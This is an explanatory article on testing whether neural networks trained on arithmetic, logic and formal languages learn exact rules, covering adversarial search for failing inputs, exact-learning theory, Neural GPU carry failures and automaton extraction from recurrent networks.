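# Searching for a model's failures to test whether its learned reasoning is exact

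## What the test asks, and how it differs from a fixed test set

Many tasks that neural networks learn have an exact rule, such as adding two numbers, deciding whether a conclusion follows from stated facts, or finding the integral of a function. A network that learns such a task from examples is not given the rule. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the examples. The network may have learned the rule, or something that agrees with the rule on almost all inputs.

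Researchers usually test a model on a *fixed test set*, a list of questions that they choose before testing and do not adapt to the model, and report the percentage it gets right. A high percentage means that the model gets most questions of that kind right, but it may still not be *exact*, meaning correct on every valid input. To test for exactness more directly, researchers let an algorithm search the valid inputs for one that the model gets wrong. The method comes from work on image recognition in the 2010s, and researchers have since applied it to networks that integrate functions, draw logical conclusions and make plans.

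### The parts of the test

The *target model* is the model under test. Its description should specify its tools and settings, because they change the answers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from 2024 and 2025 on adding pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits each. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code, which usually wrote a short program for the sum. It still made errors when it skipped the program or miscopied the program's result. Gemini with code and Gemini without it are therefore different target models.

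A *valid input* is a well-formed problem with a definite correct answer, called the *reference answer*. The tester must get the reference answer from a source other than the target model, such as a calculator, a logic solver, or a method that generates each problem together with its answer. The *attacker* is the algorithm that searches for *failing examples*, which are valid inputs where the target model's answer differs from the reference answer. It has a *budget*, usually the number of questions it may ask the target model, and often a separate limit on how far it may change the starting problem.

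In symbols, let e(x) be the target model's error on input x: 0 if its answer matches the reference answer and 1 if it does not. A fixed test set with inputs x₁, …, xₙ measures the average

(e(x₁) + e(x₂) + … + e(xₙ)) / n

while the search tries to find

max e(x), over all valid inputs x.

An exact model has a maximum error of 0, and a single failing example raises it to 1, however rare such inputs are. The same example would raise the average error on a fixed test set of n examples by only 1/n, and only if the set included it. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in *Beyond Statistical Learning* and prove that the gap between the two measures can be very large. A failing example shows that the model is not exact, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence that it is exact, because a finite search may miss failures.

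Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that produce a failing example. This rate is hard to interpret without a *random baseline*, which tests the same number of inputs or changes drawn at random, because a weak model fails often even without a search. Many researchers also report *transfer*, the share of one model's failing examples that also make another model fail.

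### An invented example: the 20-digit adder

A network might learn to add 20-digit numbers correctly except when a carry passes through eight or more digit pairs that sum to 9. A pair that sums to 9 passes on any carry it receives. In 555 + 446, the units sum to 11 and send a carry to the tens. The tens digits, 5 and 4, sum to 9, so the carry brings them to 10 and moves on to the hundreds. The same thing happens there, and the carry becomes the leading 1 of 1,001.

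Now draw the digits at random. Of the 100 equally likely digit pairs, 45 sum to 10 or more and start a carry, and 10 sum to 9. The chance that a particular column starts a carry and the next eight all pass it on is 0.45 × 0.1⁸, or 4.5 in a billion. A run of nine columns fits into twenty columns in 12 places, which brings the chance to about 5.4 in 100 million per sum. For a million random sums, the chance of meeting at least one such case is

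1 − (1 − 0.000000054)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.053.

A tester who runs a million random sums will therefore see a perfect score about 95% of the time. To have an even chance of finding the fault, the tester would need to run about 13 million.

Suppose instead that an attacker can read the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, and that this probability drops a little with each extra pair of digits that the longest chain of carries crosses. The attacker starts from a random sum and tries all 360 single-digit changes (40 digits with nine alternatives each), then keeps the variant with the lowest probability and repeats. For any digit, exactly one partner brings the pair's total to 9, so some variant always lengthens the chain while there is room to the left. The attacker reaches the fault in eight rounds, using at most 2,880 questions. If the chain reaches the left edge first, the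 attacker starts again from another sum.

This search works only if the probability falls gradually from one pair to the next. If it stayed at 0.9999 through seven pairs and collapsed at the eighth, the attacker would have no gradual change to follow and would be back to guessing.

Real networks have had cruder versions of the fault. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) found that almost all failures on 20-digit sums occurred on problems with at least three carries, two of them consecutive. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, describe an earlier one-layer network that answered 555 + 446 with 901. They tested their own improved networks on a million questions each and called a network 99.999 percent accurate if it got fewer than ten wrong, a test the invented adder would pass practically every time.

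### What the attacker can see, and how it searches

How quickly a search gets anywhere depends largely on *model access*, meaning what the attacker may see or use.

| Model access | What the attacker can do | In the adder example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Compare each answer with the reference answer | Every answer is right until a carry crosses the eighth pair, so nothing hints that longer chains are harder |
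| Probabilities | Keep any change that makes the correct answer less likely | Climb towards longer chains, as above |
| Internal states | Follow how the network carries out the calculation | Look for the point at which the network loses track of a carry |
| Weights and gradients | Calculate which changes to the input raise the error fastest | Estimate the effect of all 360 changes at once |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser scale common in AI evaluation. Black-box access lets evaluators ask questions and see outputs, grey-box access adds some internals such as probabilities, and white-box access includes everything down to the gradients. The paper notes that AI companies often give outside evaluators only black-box access.

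Access to a model's probabilities, and not just its answers, helps a search for failures more than it might seem. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built one attacker that assembled a distracting sentence word by word. It used the target model's probabilities because the score of the top answer alone stays flat across most changes and then jumps, which gives a search little guidance. Access to internal states can make a search almost unnecessary. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, analysed a one-layer adder and found that it computed each middle digit of the answer from just three neighbouring columns. They predicted that it would fail when a carry had to travel further, and experiments confirmed this.

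There are a few kinds of attackers. *Gradient attacks* use the model's weights to calculate how to change the input. A problem cannot contain half a word or half a digit, so in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) represented possible edits to a logic problem as numbers between 0 and 1 during the search, then converted the numbers to whole edits at the end. *Query-based search* tests changed inputs on the target model and keeps the changes that help the attack, as the attacker in the adder example does.

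*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of problems, mutates them and builds the next generation from the most successful. It can work with only a right-or-wrong verdict on each answer. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) used it in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* to find failures in a network that integrates functions. They also grouped the candidate problems by similarity so that one type of mistake would not crowd out the rest.

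A *trained attacker* is a network that learns to produce hard inputs because training rewards it when the target model fails. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to rename the actions and objects in planning problems. A symbolic verifier checked whether the target model's plan still reached its goal. The renamings cut the target models' planning performance by over 70 percent, much more than random renaming did.

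### Why reasoning suits the test

In image recognition, nobody can calculate the correct answer for an altered picture. A researcher changes some pixels slightly and hopes that the picture still shows the same thing, but a large enough change leaves a grey blur. For a sum, a calculator gives the correct answer however the numbers are changed. For some tasks, researchers only need a way to check the model's answer. Welleck and colleagues checked a model's integrals by having software differentiate them and compare the results with the original functions.

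Geisler and colleagues chose edits after which the correct answer can be proved. For example, a logical formula made of clauses, each a list of alternatives, is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false makes at least one alternative in every clause true. An attacker can add and delete alternatives, and the formula stays satisfiable as long as each clause keeps one that this assignment makes true, so there is no need to run a solver. Every altered problem is valid, so the attacker can change the original as much as the tester allows. Geisler and colleagues add that, given enough capacity and computing power, a model can in principle be both accurate and robust on such problems. A failing example therefore shows a fault in the model, whereas in other fields it might be an unavoidable result of making the model accurate on other examples.

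Changing one word in a puzzle can change the correct answer. A puzzle might state that Mark is smart, and that if Mark is smart then John is tall. If "smart" becomes "intelligent" in the first statement, a casual reader notices no difference, but the rule no longer applies and the puzzle no longer shows that John is tall. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this distorts tests that keep the old reference answers. Two standard word-swapping attacks on a network that judges such puzzles appeared to succeed 81 and 84 percent of the time, but most of the network's supposed failures came from out-of-date reference answers. Once a solver had recomputed those answers, the rates were 22 and 10 percent.

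### What counts as a failure when answers vary

A language model usually samples its answer from the probabilities it calculates, so it can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. The tester can count a question as a failure if the model gets it wrong even once, or only if it gets it wrong on most tries. Strictly, exactness allows no wrong answers. The first rule fits that reading, but it counts occasional errors together with questions the model gets wrong most of the time, which are the only failures under the second rule.

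The carrying mistakes that Bie and colleagues studied are largely independent of one another. The models tend to make them where a column sums to 9 or 10, just below or at the threshold for a carry. Each such column fails with a small probability p regardless of the others, so a sum with n such columns is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent and n is 10, that probability is about 90 percent.

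An attacker can find failing examples for a model of this sort just by asking enough questions. Suppose the model errs on one try in a hundred, whatever the question. An attacker that asks a thousand questions once each will collect about ten wrong answers, and the model will probably get all ten questions right on a second try. Those ten errors show that the model isn't strictly exact, but they aren't evidence of a gap in its rule. The adder's failures would be, because it gets the same sums wrong every time. The remedy is to rerun each failing example several times and report how often the error recurs.

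The rule for counting failures can greatly change the result. Welleck and colleagues had their target network produce a ranked list of likely answers, and counted a failure either when the top answer was wrong ("Fail@1") or when all of the top k answers were wrong ("Fail@k"). On functions of the form k₁x⁴², with k₁ no greater than 100, the top answer was wrong 45.5 percent of the time. The top ten were all wrong 6.1 percent of the time, and the top fifty were never all wrong. The weakness therefore matters far less to someone who can check each candidate by differentiating it than to someone who takes the first answer.

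### From altered images to tests of exactness

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used gradients to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it, and for every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. On handwritten digits, none of the deliberately changed images got the right label, but about half of the images with random noise did, even though the noise was roughly sixteen times as strong and made them barely readable. They described "pockets" of failure that random sampling around an image rarely hits. In the digit experiments, images designed to make one network fail produced error rates between 2 and 87 percent on the others.

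Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a much faster way to generate adversarial images and argued that networks are vulnerable to them because they behave largely linearly. Theorists are still studying the question, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Jia and Liang applied the idea to language in 2017. They tested models that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, adding to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, fell from 75 to 36. On the four models they studied most closely, the average fell from about 76 to 31 when they added the most damaging of up to five candidate sentences, and to about 43 when they added one at random. Most of the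 drop therefore came from adding this kind of sentence at all, and choosing the most damaging one lowered the score by about 12 more points. People's scores fell by only 3.4 points with a random sentence. Those models are long obsolete, but Obadinma and Zhu's results show that carefully chosen changes of wording can still make reasoning models of the mid-2020s fail.

In 1988 the computer scientist Dana Angluin described a learner that can present its current guess to a teacher and ask for a counterexample. György and colleagues revived this idea of exact learning in 2025 as a goal for AI systems that reason. To check whether a model has reached it, they proposed using attack algorithms from adversarial research, including ones with access to the model under test. These algorithms search for counterexamples, as Angluin's teacher does, but may miss one that exists. György and colleagues concede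 that full verification is very hard, since even checking a network that only compares two m-bit numbers might require trying all 2²ᵐ pairs. For the 20-digit adder, there are 10⁴⁰ sums to try.

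## Theory: why a high score on random inputs does not show exactness

In a June 2025 position paper, György and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that developers train reasoning models towards the wrong goal. Ordinary training makes errors rare on average over inputs that resemble the training data. Deduction requires every step to be correct, because a single error can invalidate the conclusion, and a well-posed problem has a correct answer whether or not anything like it appeared in training. They also prove that a learner that sees only random examples may need an enormous number of them to tell the exact rule from one that is nearly right.

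### Average loss and worst-case loss

A *loss* measures how bad a model's answer is. The simplest is the error e(x) defined earlier, 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. A *distribution* ρ assigns a probability ρ(x) to every input x, and the model's *expected loss* under ρ is its average error when inputs arrive with those probabilities:

L(ρ) = sum over all x of ρ(x) · e(x)

For any fixed model, the average error on n random examples from ρ will usually be within about 1/√n of L(ρ). Statistical learning relies on results like this. A developer who makes the error small on a large enough sample can expect it to be small on new inputs from the same source. Some rare inputs will be missing from the sample, but they will seldom appear later either, so they barely affect the average.

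The *worst-case loss*, L*, is the maximum of e(x) over all valid inputs, which a search for failures is meant to find. It is also the largest expected loss that any distribution can produce. The expected loss L(ρ) is a weighted average of e(x), so it cannot exceed L*, and it equals L* when ρ puts all its probability on the worst input. Doing well under every distribution is therefore the same as being exact.

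György and colleagues think that the developer of a general-purpose system is in roughly this position, because nobody knows in advance what people will ask it. Developers collect data that seems to have good coverage, test the model on more and more benchmarks, and add data wherever it does badly. Each benchmark is one more distribution, and a model can do well on any number of them and still fail on the next.

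### Two rules that almost always agree

Their main example needs only two rules for comparing a pair of m-bit numbers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1 written in binary. One rule answers yes if the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other answers yes only if it is strictly larger. Both are very simple. The first checks whether the left number minus the right is at least 0, and the second checks whether it is at least 1.

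The rules disagree only when the two numbers are equal. There are 2ᵐ equal pairs among 2²ᵐ pairs in all, a share of 2⁻ᵐ. For m = 16 that is 65,536 out of about 4.3 billion, or one pair in 65,536. Suppose that the correct rule is "at least as large" and that a network has learned "strictly larger". On random pairs it will be 99.9985 percent accurate. The chance that a test of 10,000 random pairs includes even one equal pair is

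1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^10,000 ≈ 0.14

so about six times out of seven the network gets a perfect score. A tester would need about 45,000 random pairs for an even chance of including an equal one, and about 196,000 for a 95 percent chance. A tester who thinks of asking about 7 and 7 needs one question.

Gaps in the data do not explain the difficulty, because the uniform distribution gives every pair the same probability and each rule outputs yes for about half of all pairs. The network's expected loss depends only on the distribution. It is 1/65,536 if all pairs are equally likely, 1/2 if half the pairs drawn are ties, and 1 if all of them are ties.

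### How many random examples a learner needs

György and colleagues derive such limits from a general theorem. For any set of candidate rules and any distribution of inputs, let p be the smallest probability with which two of the candidates disagree on a random input. If a learner sees fewer than 1/(2p) random examples with their correct answers, then whatever its learning method, there is at least one candidate that it has at least a 1/4 chance of failing to identify when that candidate is the correct rule.

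The proof compares two candidates, A and B, that disagree with probability p. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, none of the n examples falls where A and B disagree, and the training data are then the same whichever rule is correct. From the same data a learner returns the same answer, which must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Hence

P(failure when A is correct) + P(failure when B is correct) ≥ (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 1 − np

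When n is below 1/(2p), the right-hand side is more than 1/2, so at least one of the two failure probabilities is more than 1/4.

For 16-bit numbers, p is 1/65,536 and the threshold is 32,768 examples. With 10,000 examples, by the same inequality, the chance of failure on one of the rules is at least 43 percent. Getting most answers right takes far fewer examples. For simple rules like these on d input bits, on the order of d² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, bring the average error below 1/d under any distribution. The threshold for exactness doubles with every bit added to the two numbers, and for 64-bit numbers it is about 9 quintillion examples. The same reasoning applies to a tester who sees only a model's answers to random pairs and must decide which of the two rules the model follows.

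György and colleagues point out a weakness in the theorem. It guarantees failure on some candidate, which may not be the one anybody cares about. For example, a program that always returns "at least as large" has learned that rule perfectly without any examples.

The proof uses symmetry to get a result about a particular rule. A learner is symmetric under some change to the data if making the change before training has the same effect as making it to the learned rule afterwards. A standard fully connected network, starting from random weights, is symmetric under reordering its input positions and under swapping yes and no. Swapping the left and right numbers throughout the training data turns the rule "left at least as large as right" into "right at least as large as left", and reversing all the answers then turns that into "left strictly larger than right". The network must therefore be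 equally likely to fail on either rule. Since the probability of failure is at least 1/4 for one of them, it is at least 1/4 for each rule, including the one the developer wanted.

This argument does not carry over directly to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, because a transformer distinguishes between input positions. But an untrained transformer treats all symbols alike. Exchanging 0 and 1 everywhere makes the larger number the smaller one, and reversing the answers as well again turns "at least as large" into "strictly larger". The threshold is again 32,768.

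The theorem covers only a transformer that starts from random weights and learns from random pairs to give one of two answers. It doesn't apply to a language model, which has already learned from its training text to treat 0 and 1 differently and so lacks the symmetry the proof relies on. The theorem also doesn't imply that a transformer cannot represent the rule, or that it will fail when someone chooses the examples or teaches it to write out its steps. When György and colleagues taught a transformer to write out its steps on logic puzzles, its accuracy rose to nearly perfect but not exact. They conclude more broadly that a learner with few built-in preferences needs more examples because it is more general. A system that has to handle ordinary language needs to be quite general.

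### The Neural GPU

The argument so far doesn't establish that real training produces such near misses, but training did produce them in the Neural GPU, a network for arithmetic that Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). They reported that it learned a method of binary multiplication that worked perfectly on numbers much longer than those in training, up to about 2,000 bits, the longest they could test.

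A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested inputs that random sampling almost never produces. Networks that got more than 99 percent of long random sums right typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 binary places. The chance of a carry that long is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, so random testing would hardly ever reveal the failure.

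Training on long carries only raised the carry length at which the networks failed. After training on 20-digit numbers, they usually handled carries of 20 places but not of 30. Price and colleagues also trained a decimal adder 1,121 times from different random starting points. In 94 percent of the runs, the network failed on more than half of the test sums once carries reached 7 to 9 digits. In the best run, this didn't happen until carries reached 112 digits. Random sums would barely separate the best network from a typical one, because even a 7-digit carry has only about a one in ten million chance of occurring. Multiplication failed in odder ways, with one network multiplying 2 by 2 correctly but getting it wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it.

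### Learning from a teacher's counterexamples

A few well-chosen questions expose faults like these, and the theory of learning from chosen questions goes back to Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a learner that tries to identify an unknown set by questioning a teacher who always answers correctly. In a *membership query*, the learner names one item and asks whether it belongs to the set. In an *equivalence query*, the learner guesses the whole set and asks whether the guess is right. If it is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, an item on which the guess and the true set differ. The teacher may pick any counterexample, even the least helpful, and the learner must still end with a guess that is exactly right.

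Angluin illustrates this with poker. The unknown set consists of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. In a membership query, the learner might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, and the teacher would answer no. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could refute this with the same two hands, since the twos fit the description but lose. A hand that wins on a high card alone would also refute it.

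Membership queries alone are rarely enough because, as *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes, finitely many answers about single items generally leave several possible sets open. In 1987, Angluin showed that a learner with both kinds of query can efficiently identify finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. The number of queries her algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the machine's size and the length of the counterexamples. The Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* explain the algorithm.

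Counterexamples can also be nearly useless. Suppose the unknown set contains a single string of n bits. If the learner guesses a wrong string, the teacher can return that same string as the counterexample, which rules out only that string. The learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. If the learner can also guess the empty set, one query is enough, because the only possible counterexample is the hidden string.

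Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly, and suggested instead testing the guess on random examples and accepting it if it passes them all. A guess that is wrong on a share ε of inputs passes q such tests with probability (1 − ε)^q. With enough tests, the learner very probably ends with a rule that is nearly right, but not necessarily exact. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) restates the known result that exact learning from equivalence queries alone is at least as hard as learning a nearly correct rule from random examples under any distribution. A fixed test set of random questions replaces equivalence queries in the same way as Angluin's random examples.

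### How an attacker falls short of the teacher

An attacker tries to find counterexamples more effectively than random sampling does. The target model corresponds to the learner's guess. To recognise a counterexample, the attacker needs the reference answer, and getting that answer is a membership query. An attack therefore uses many membership queries in place of one equivalence query.

Angluin's teacher returns a counterexample whenever one exists, so its "yes" proves that the guess is right. An attacker's failure to find a counterexample doesn't prove this, because the attacker may be unable to reach some inputs. For example, an attacker that changes only the last few bits of pairs whose leading bits differ will never produce an equal pair, so it will miss any errors on equal pairs.

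One valid failing example refutes exactness, provided the reference answer is correct, but searches that find no failures prove exactness only if together they cover every valid input. That is sometimes possible. For example, a small network could be run on all 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit numbers. IMSI's *Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a mathematics institute's account of a talk by Dale Schuurmans of Google DeepMind, describes another case. Schuurmans and colleagues tested a language model on all 1,857 rules of a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program, and it made no mistakes. Every step of a computation on that machine applies one of those rules, so a finite check can cover inputs of any length, as long as the model keeps giving the same answers.

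For tasks with inputs of unlimited length, there is no general way to know when testing has gone far enough. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) proves that no algorithm can take descriptions of any two step-by-step procedures and return a length L such that, if the two behave alike on all inputs up to length L, they behave alike on all inputs. The proof uses the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given program ever stops. If two procedures both run a third program for one step per digit of the input, and act differently only if it has stopped, then comparing them on all inputs up to length L would reveal whether the third program ever stops.

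Papazov and colleagues also built faulty procedures on purpose. Their false binary adder matches every step of the correct method on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. It needs 14 internal states and the correct adder needs 11, so a wrong rule that passes every short test need not be much more complicated than the right one.

### Exact learning from chosen examples

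The lower bounds assume random examples, but someone who already knows the rule can choose better ones. György and colleagues prove this for the *maximum-margin classifier*, which places the boundary between yes and no as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. For any linear rule on d bits, this method can recover the rule exactly from a suitable set of at most 2d + 2 examples. For two 16-bit numbers, that is at most 66 of the 4.3 billion possible examples. However, the set has to suit both the rule and the learner, and György and colleagues expect that a multilayer network trained on the same 66 examples would do very poorly.

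*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves a comparable result for neural networks. Each training example shows a single local step, such as what to do with two bits in the same column, rather than a complete sum. The examples are encoded so that they do not interfere with one another. The network applies these steps repeatedly, and a rounding operation corrects its output each time. For adding two 10-bit numbers, 40 examples are enough, although there are about a million such sums. The proof applies to the average of many two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, and it guarantees exactness with high probability. It does not conflict with the lower bounds, because the designers break the algorithm into steps before training.

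Papazov and colleagues give the learner less help. Their networks work on a grid, reading one cell, writing a symbol and moving on. They are trained on records of what the correct procedure reads, writes and does at each step, but not on its internal state. The record of steps matters because E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone. Some networks trained on 25 recorded binary additions, with numbers of at most three digits, learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. The tests included numbers made of one repeated digit because the Neural GPU had failed on such inputs.

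The researchers then extracted a small explicit state machine from the trained networks and proved that it adds correctly at every length. They did the same for multiplication and for a machine that can run any program. Extending the proof to the networks themselves requires a further assumption, such as that their internal state never drifts too far from the extracted machine's. Experiments support this assumption but do not prove it.

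In their experiments, five of six configurations reached the 5,000-digit limit, even though the larger networks had enough capacity to represent the faulty adder and the training data did not rule it out. This makes the worst-case theorems less of a concern in practice. Short or random examples cannot guarantee that a network learns the right rule, but training may still favour it, for reasons not yet explained.

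### The dispute over exactness as a goal

György and colleagues consider the objection that present methods are working because developers keep finding errors and training them away, and that models might in time become exact, or so nearly exact that nobody notices the difference. They grant that this could happen, but argue that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable once a model acts on its own in settings where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also argue that naming exactness as the goal would speed up progress even without a change of method. They add that developers have fixed many of the reported failures in each generation of models, but people have then found new ones of the same kind.

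Later work gives some support for this. Turan (2025), in *On the brittleness of large language models*, describes models that do well on hard tasks but still make errors in deciding whether an element belongs to a set. Schuurmans, in the talk that IMSI reported, argued that a model that can explain Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, must still make errors when it runs the algorithm on large enough graphs. But Turan's result concerns models of 2025, and later ones may no longer make those errors. Schuurmans's argument is about present training methods, since he also holds that language models can in principle run any program.

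A more serious difficulty for the case is that a system can be reliable even if the model inside it is not. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, wrote the correctness proofs for Papazov and colleagues' extracted machines. The researchers verified the arguments and a program checked the finite parts, so nobody had to show that GPT-6 Astra is exact. György and colleagues accept that when a formal checker checks a model's output, a failure of learning wastes time but does not produce wrong answers. They object that someone or something must first translate the question into formal language. They cite a system from early 2025 that translated 76 percent of familiar problems correctly and 46 percent of unfamiliar ones. Those figures are old, but even a perfect checker certifies only the formal statement, which may not match what the user asked.

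Exactness may also be more than practical uses need. If a network that mishandles only ties compared one random pair of 16-bit numbers a day, it would meet a tie about once in 180 years. But real pairs are not random. Two bids or two dates are often equal, so the network would fail regularly. This is a good reason to distrust a score on random inputs, but it does not show that every use requires exactness. György and colleagues accept that practice may not strictly need it, but they value it because designers of an exact system do not have to decide which failures are acceptable. Some theorists have relaxed the goal. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) lets the learner stop before it has identified the target exactly, and assumes counterexamples that are less adversarial than Angluin's.

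One could object that people also make mistakes in long sums, yet we don't conclude that they can't add. György and colleagues do not discuss this objection, but they observe that formal systems already deduce without error, which makes a calculator a fairer comparison for a sum than a person. A person's slip also rarely recurs, whereas someone who says every time that 7 is not at least as large as 7 has learned a different rule.

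## Experiments on networks trained on formal languages and chess moves

A *formal language* is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as all strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Researchers can train a small network to accept the strings in the set and reject all others, then check any of its answers against the rule. They can also check the moves of a network trained on chess, because the rules of chess determine whether a move is legal in any position. Searches have found errors in such networks even when the networks scored perfectly on both their training and test sets.

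### Extracting an automaton from a network

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) studies recurrent networks, which were common in language processing before transformers replaced them. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its *state vector*, after each symbol. After the last symbol, a classifier uses the state vector to accept or reject the string.

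A finite automaton has only a fixed number of states. A table gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol, and the automaton accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, two states are enough to check whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A person can read a small automaton and compare it with the true rule, which is hardly possible with a network's weights. Weiss and colleagues therefore looked for a way to extract an automaton from a trained network that gives the same answers as the network.

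They used L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton from membership and equivalence queries. L* is the learner and the trained network is the teacher. To answer a membership query, the researchers simply run the string through the network. Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can compare an automaton with a network on every possible string. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building a second automaton from the network's state vectors:

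1. L* asks the network about short strings until the answers fit together into an automaton, and proposes that automaton.
2. The algorithm sorts the network's possible state vectors into groups and treats each group as one state of the second automaton. At first there is only one group.
3. It explores the two automata in parallel, starting with the shortest strings. For each string, it records which group the network's state vector falls into and which state L*'s automaton reaches.
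4. If the network and L*'s automaton classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. L* uses it to improve its automaton and proposes a new one.
5. Sometimes two strings fall into the same group but lead to different states of L*'s automaton. The algorithm then finds an ending that makes L*'s automaton accept one string and reject the other, adds it to both, and runs the results through the network. If the network disagrees with L*'s automaton on either string, L* gets a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the group mixes state vectors that the network treats differently, so the algorithm splits the group and explores again.
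6. The extraction ends when the two automata match or time runs out.

Suppose L*'s current automaton handles brackets nested up to two deep. It reaches different states after "(" and "((", but the network's state vectors for these strings fall into the same group. Adding ")" to both strings shows the difference, because the automaton accepts "()" and rejects "(()". If the network also accepts the first and rejects the second, the algorithm splits the group. If the network accepts "(()", L* gets a counterexample.

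In this last case the network has also made a mistake, since "(()" is unbalanced. But a counterexample shows only that the automaton differs from the network, and the network may be right. For instance, the same automaton rejects "((()))" because the brackets are nested three deep, while a good network accepts it. To tell whether the network is wrong, the researchers must compare its answer with the true rule, which L* never uses.

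### Errors in networks with perfect scores

Weiss and colleagues trained two recurrent networks on strings of letters and brackets, using about 44,600 examples with brackets nested up to 11 levels deep. Both networks classified every training string correctly. The first automata L* produced handled only shallow nesting, and each counterexample led to an automaton that handled one more level. For one of the networks, the first eight counterexamples took about 32 seconds to find. The ninth, which took another 10.7 seconds, was an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

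The researchers also tried answering the equivalence queries by random sampling, with up to 1,000 strings of each length. In 400 seconds this found two counterexamples for the same network, and the network had classified both correctly. Random strings of letters and brackets are mostly unbalanced, so a crude automaton that rejects almost everything matches the network on nearly all of them.

Another network learned to recognise simple e-mail addresses and scored 100 percent on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. After 1.6 seconds, the search found its second counterexample, "25.net", which the network accepted although it has no @ sign. The search found seven counterexamples before time ran out. Three were network errors. The network classified the other four, such as "@@y.net", correctly, but L*'s automaton did not. Random sampling found no counterexamples in 400 seconds.

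The test set did not reveal these errors because its strings came from the same generator as the training strings. The generator made negative examples by adding, removing, changing or moving up to nine characters in valid addresses, so the test set mostly contained the kinds of mistake that the network had already learned to reject.

A third network learned a language in which the digits 1 to 5 must all appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It too scored 100 percent on its training and test sets. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed an automaton that matched the true rule exactly. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepts "aca11", which contains none of the digits from 2 to 5. If the researchers had stopped at the correct automaton, they would have concluded that the network had learned the rule. After 400 seconds, L*'s automaton had grown to 118 states,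 compared with seven for the true rule, because it also had to reproduce the network's errors.

### When extraction finds the right rule, and its limits

Extraction often recovered the correct rule. For each of the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of simple languages over 0 and 1, it returned the right automaton in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and the final extracted automaton was identical to the target in 36 cases.

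The extraction can still end too early, because it stops when the two automata match each other, even if both differ from the network. In one of the 54 cases, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. To make this less likely, the researchers gave the algorithm one accepted and one rejected string at the start and made the first split much finer than later ones.

L* also handles irregular errors poorly. If a network has not learned a simple rule, the automaton keeps growing until time runs out. For the e-mail network, it reached 134 states and still agreed with the network on the training strings barely more often than chance. Such an automaton is useless as a description of the network, but the counterexamples are unaffected because the algorithm runs each one through the network before returning it. Weiss and colleagues report that many networks with perfect training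 and test scores had simple errors of this kind.

A search for differences between an automaton and a network finds the network's errors only as a by-product. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) searches for these errors directly. Whenever the learning algorithm L* proposes an automaton, the method compares it with the true rule. Standard algorithms can make this comparison exactly when both are finite automata. If the proposed automaton accepts a string that the rule forbids, the method runs the network on that string. If the network also accepts it, the string is an error by the network. Otherwise, the string is a counterexample that L* uses to improve the automaton. If the proposed automaton accepts no forbidden strings, the method compares it with the network on random strings.

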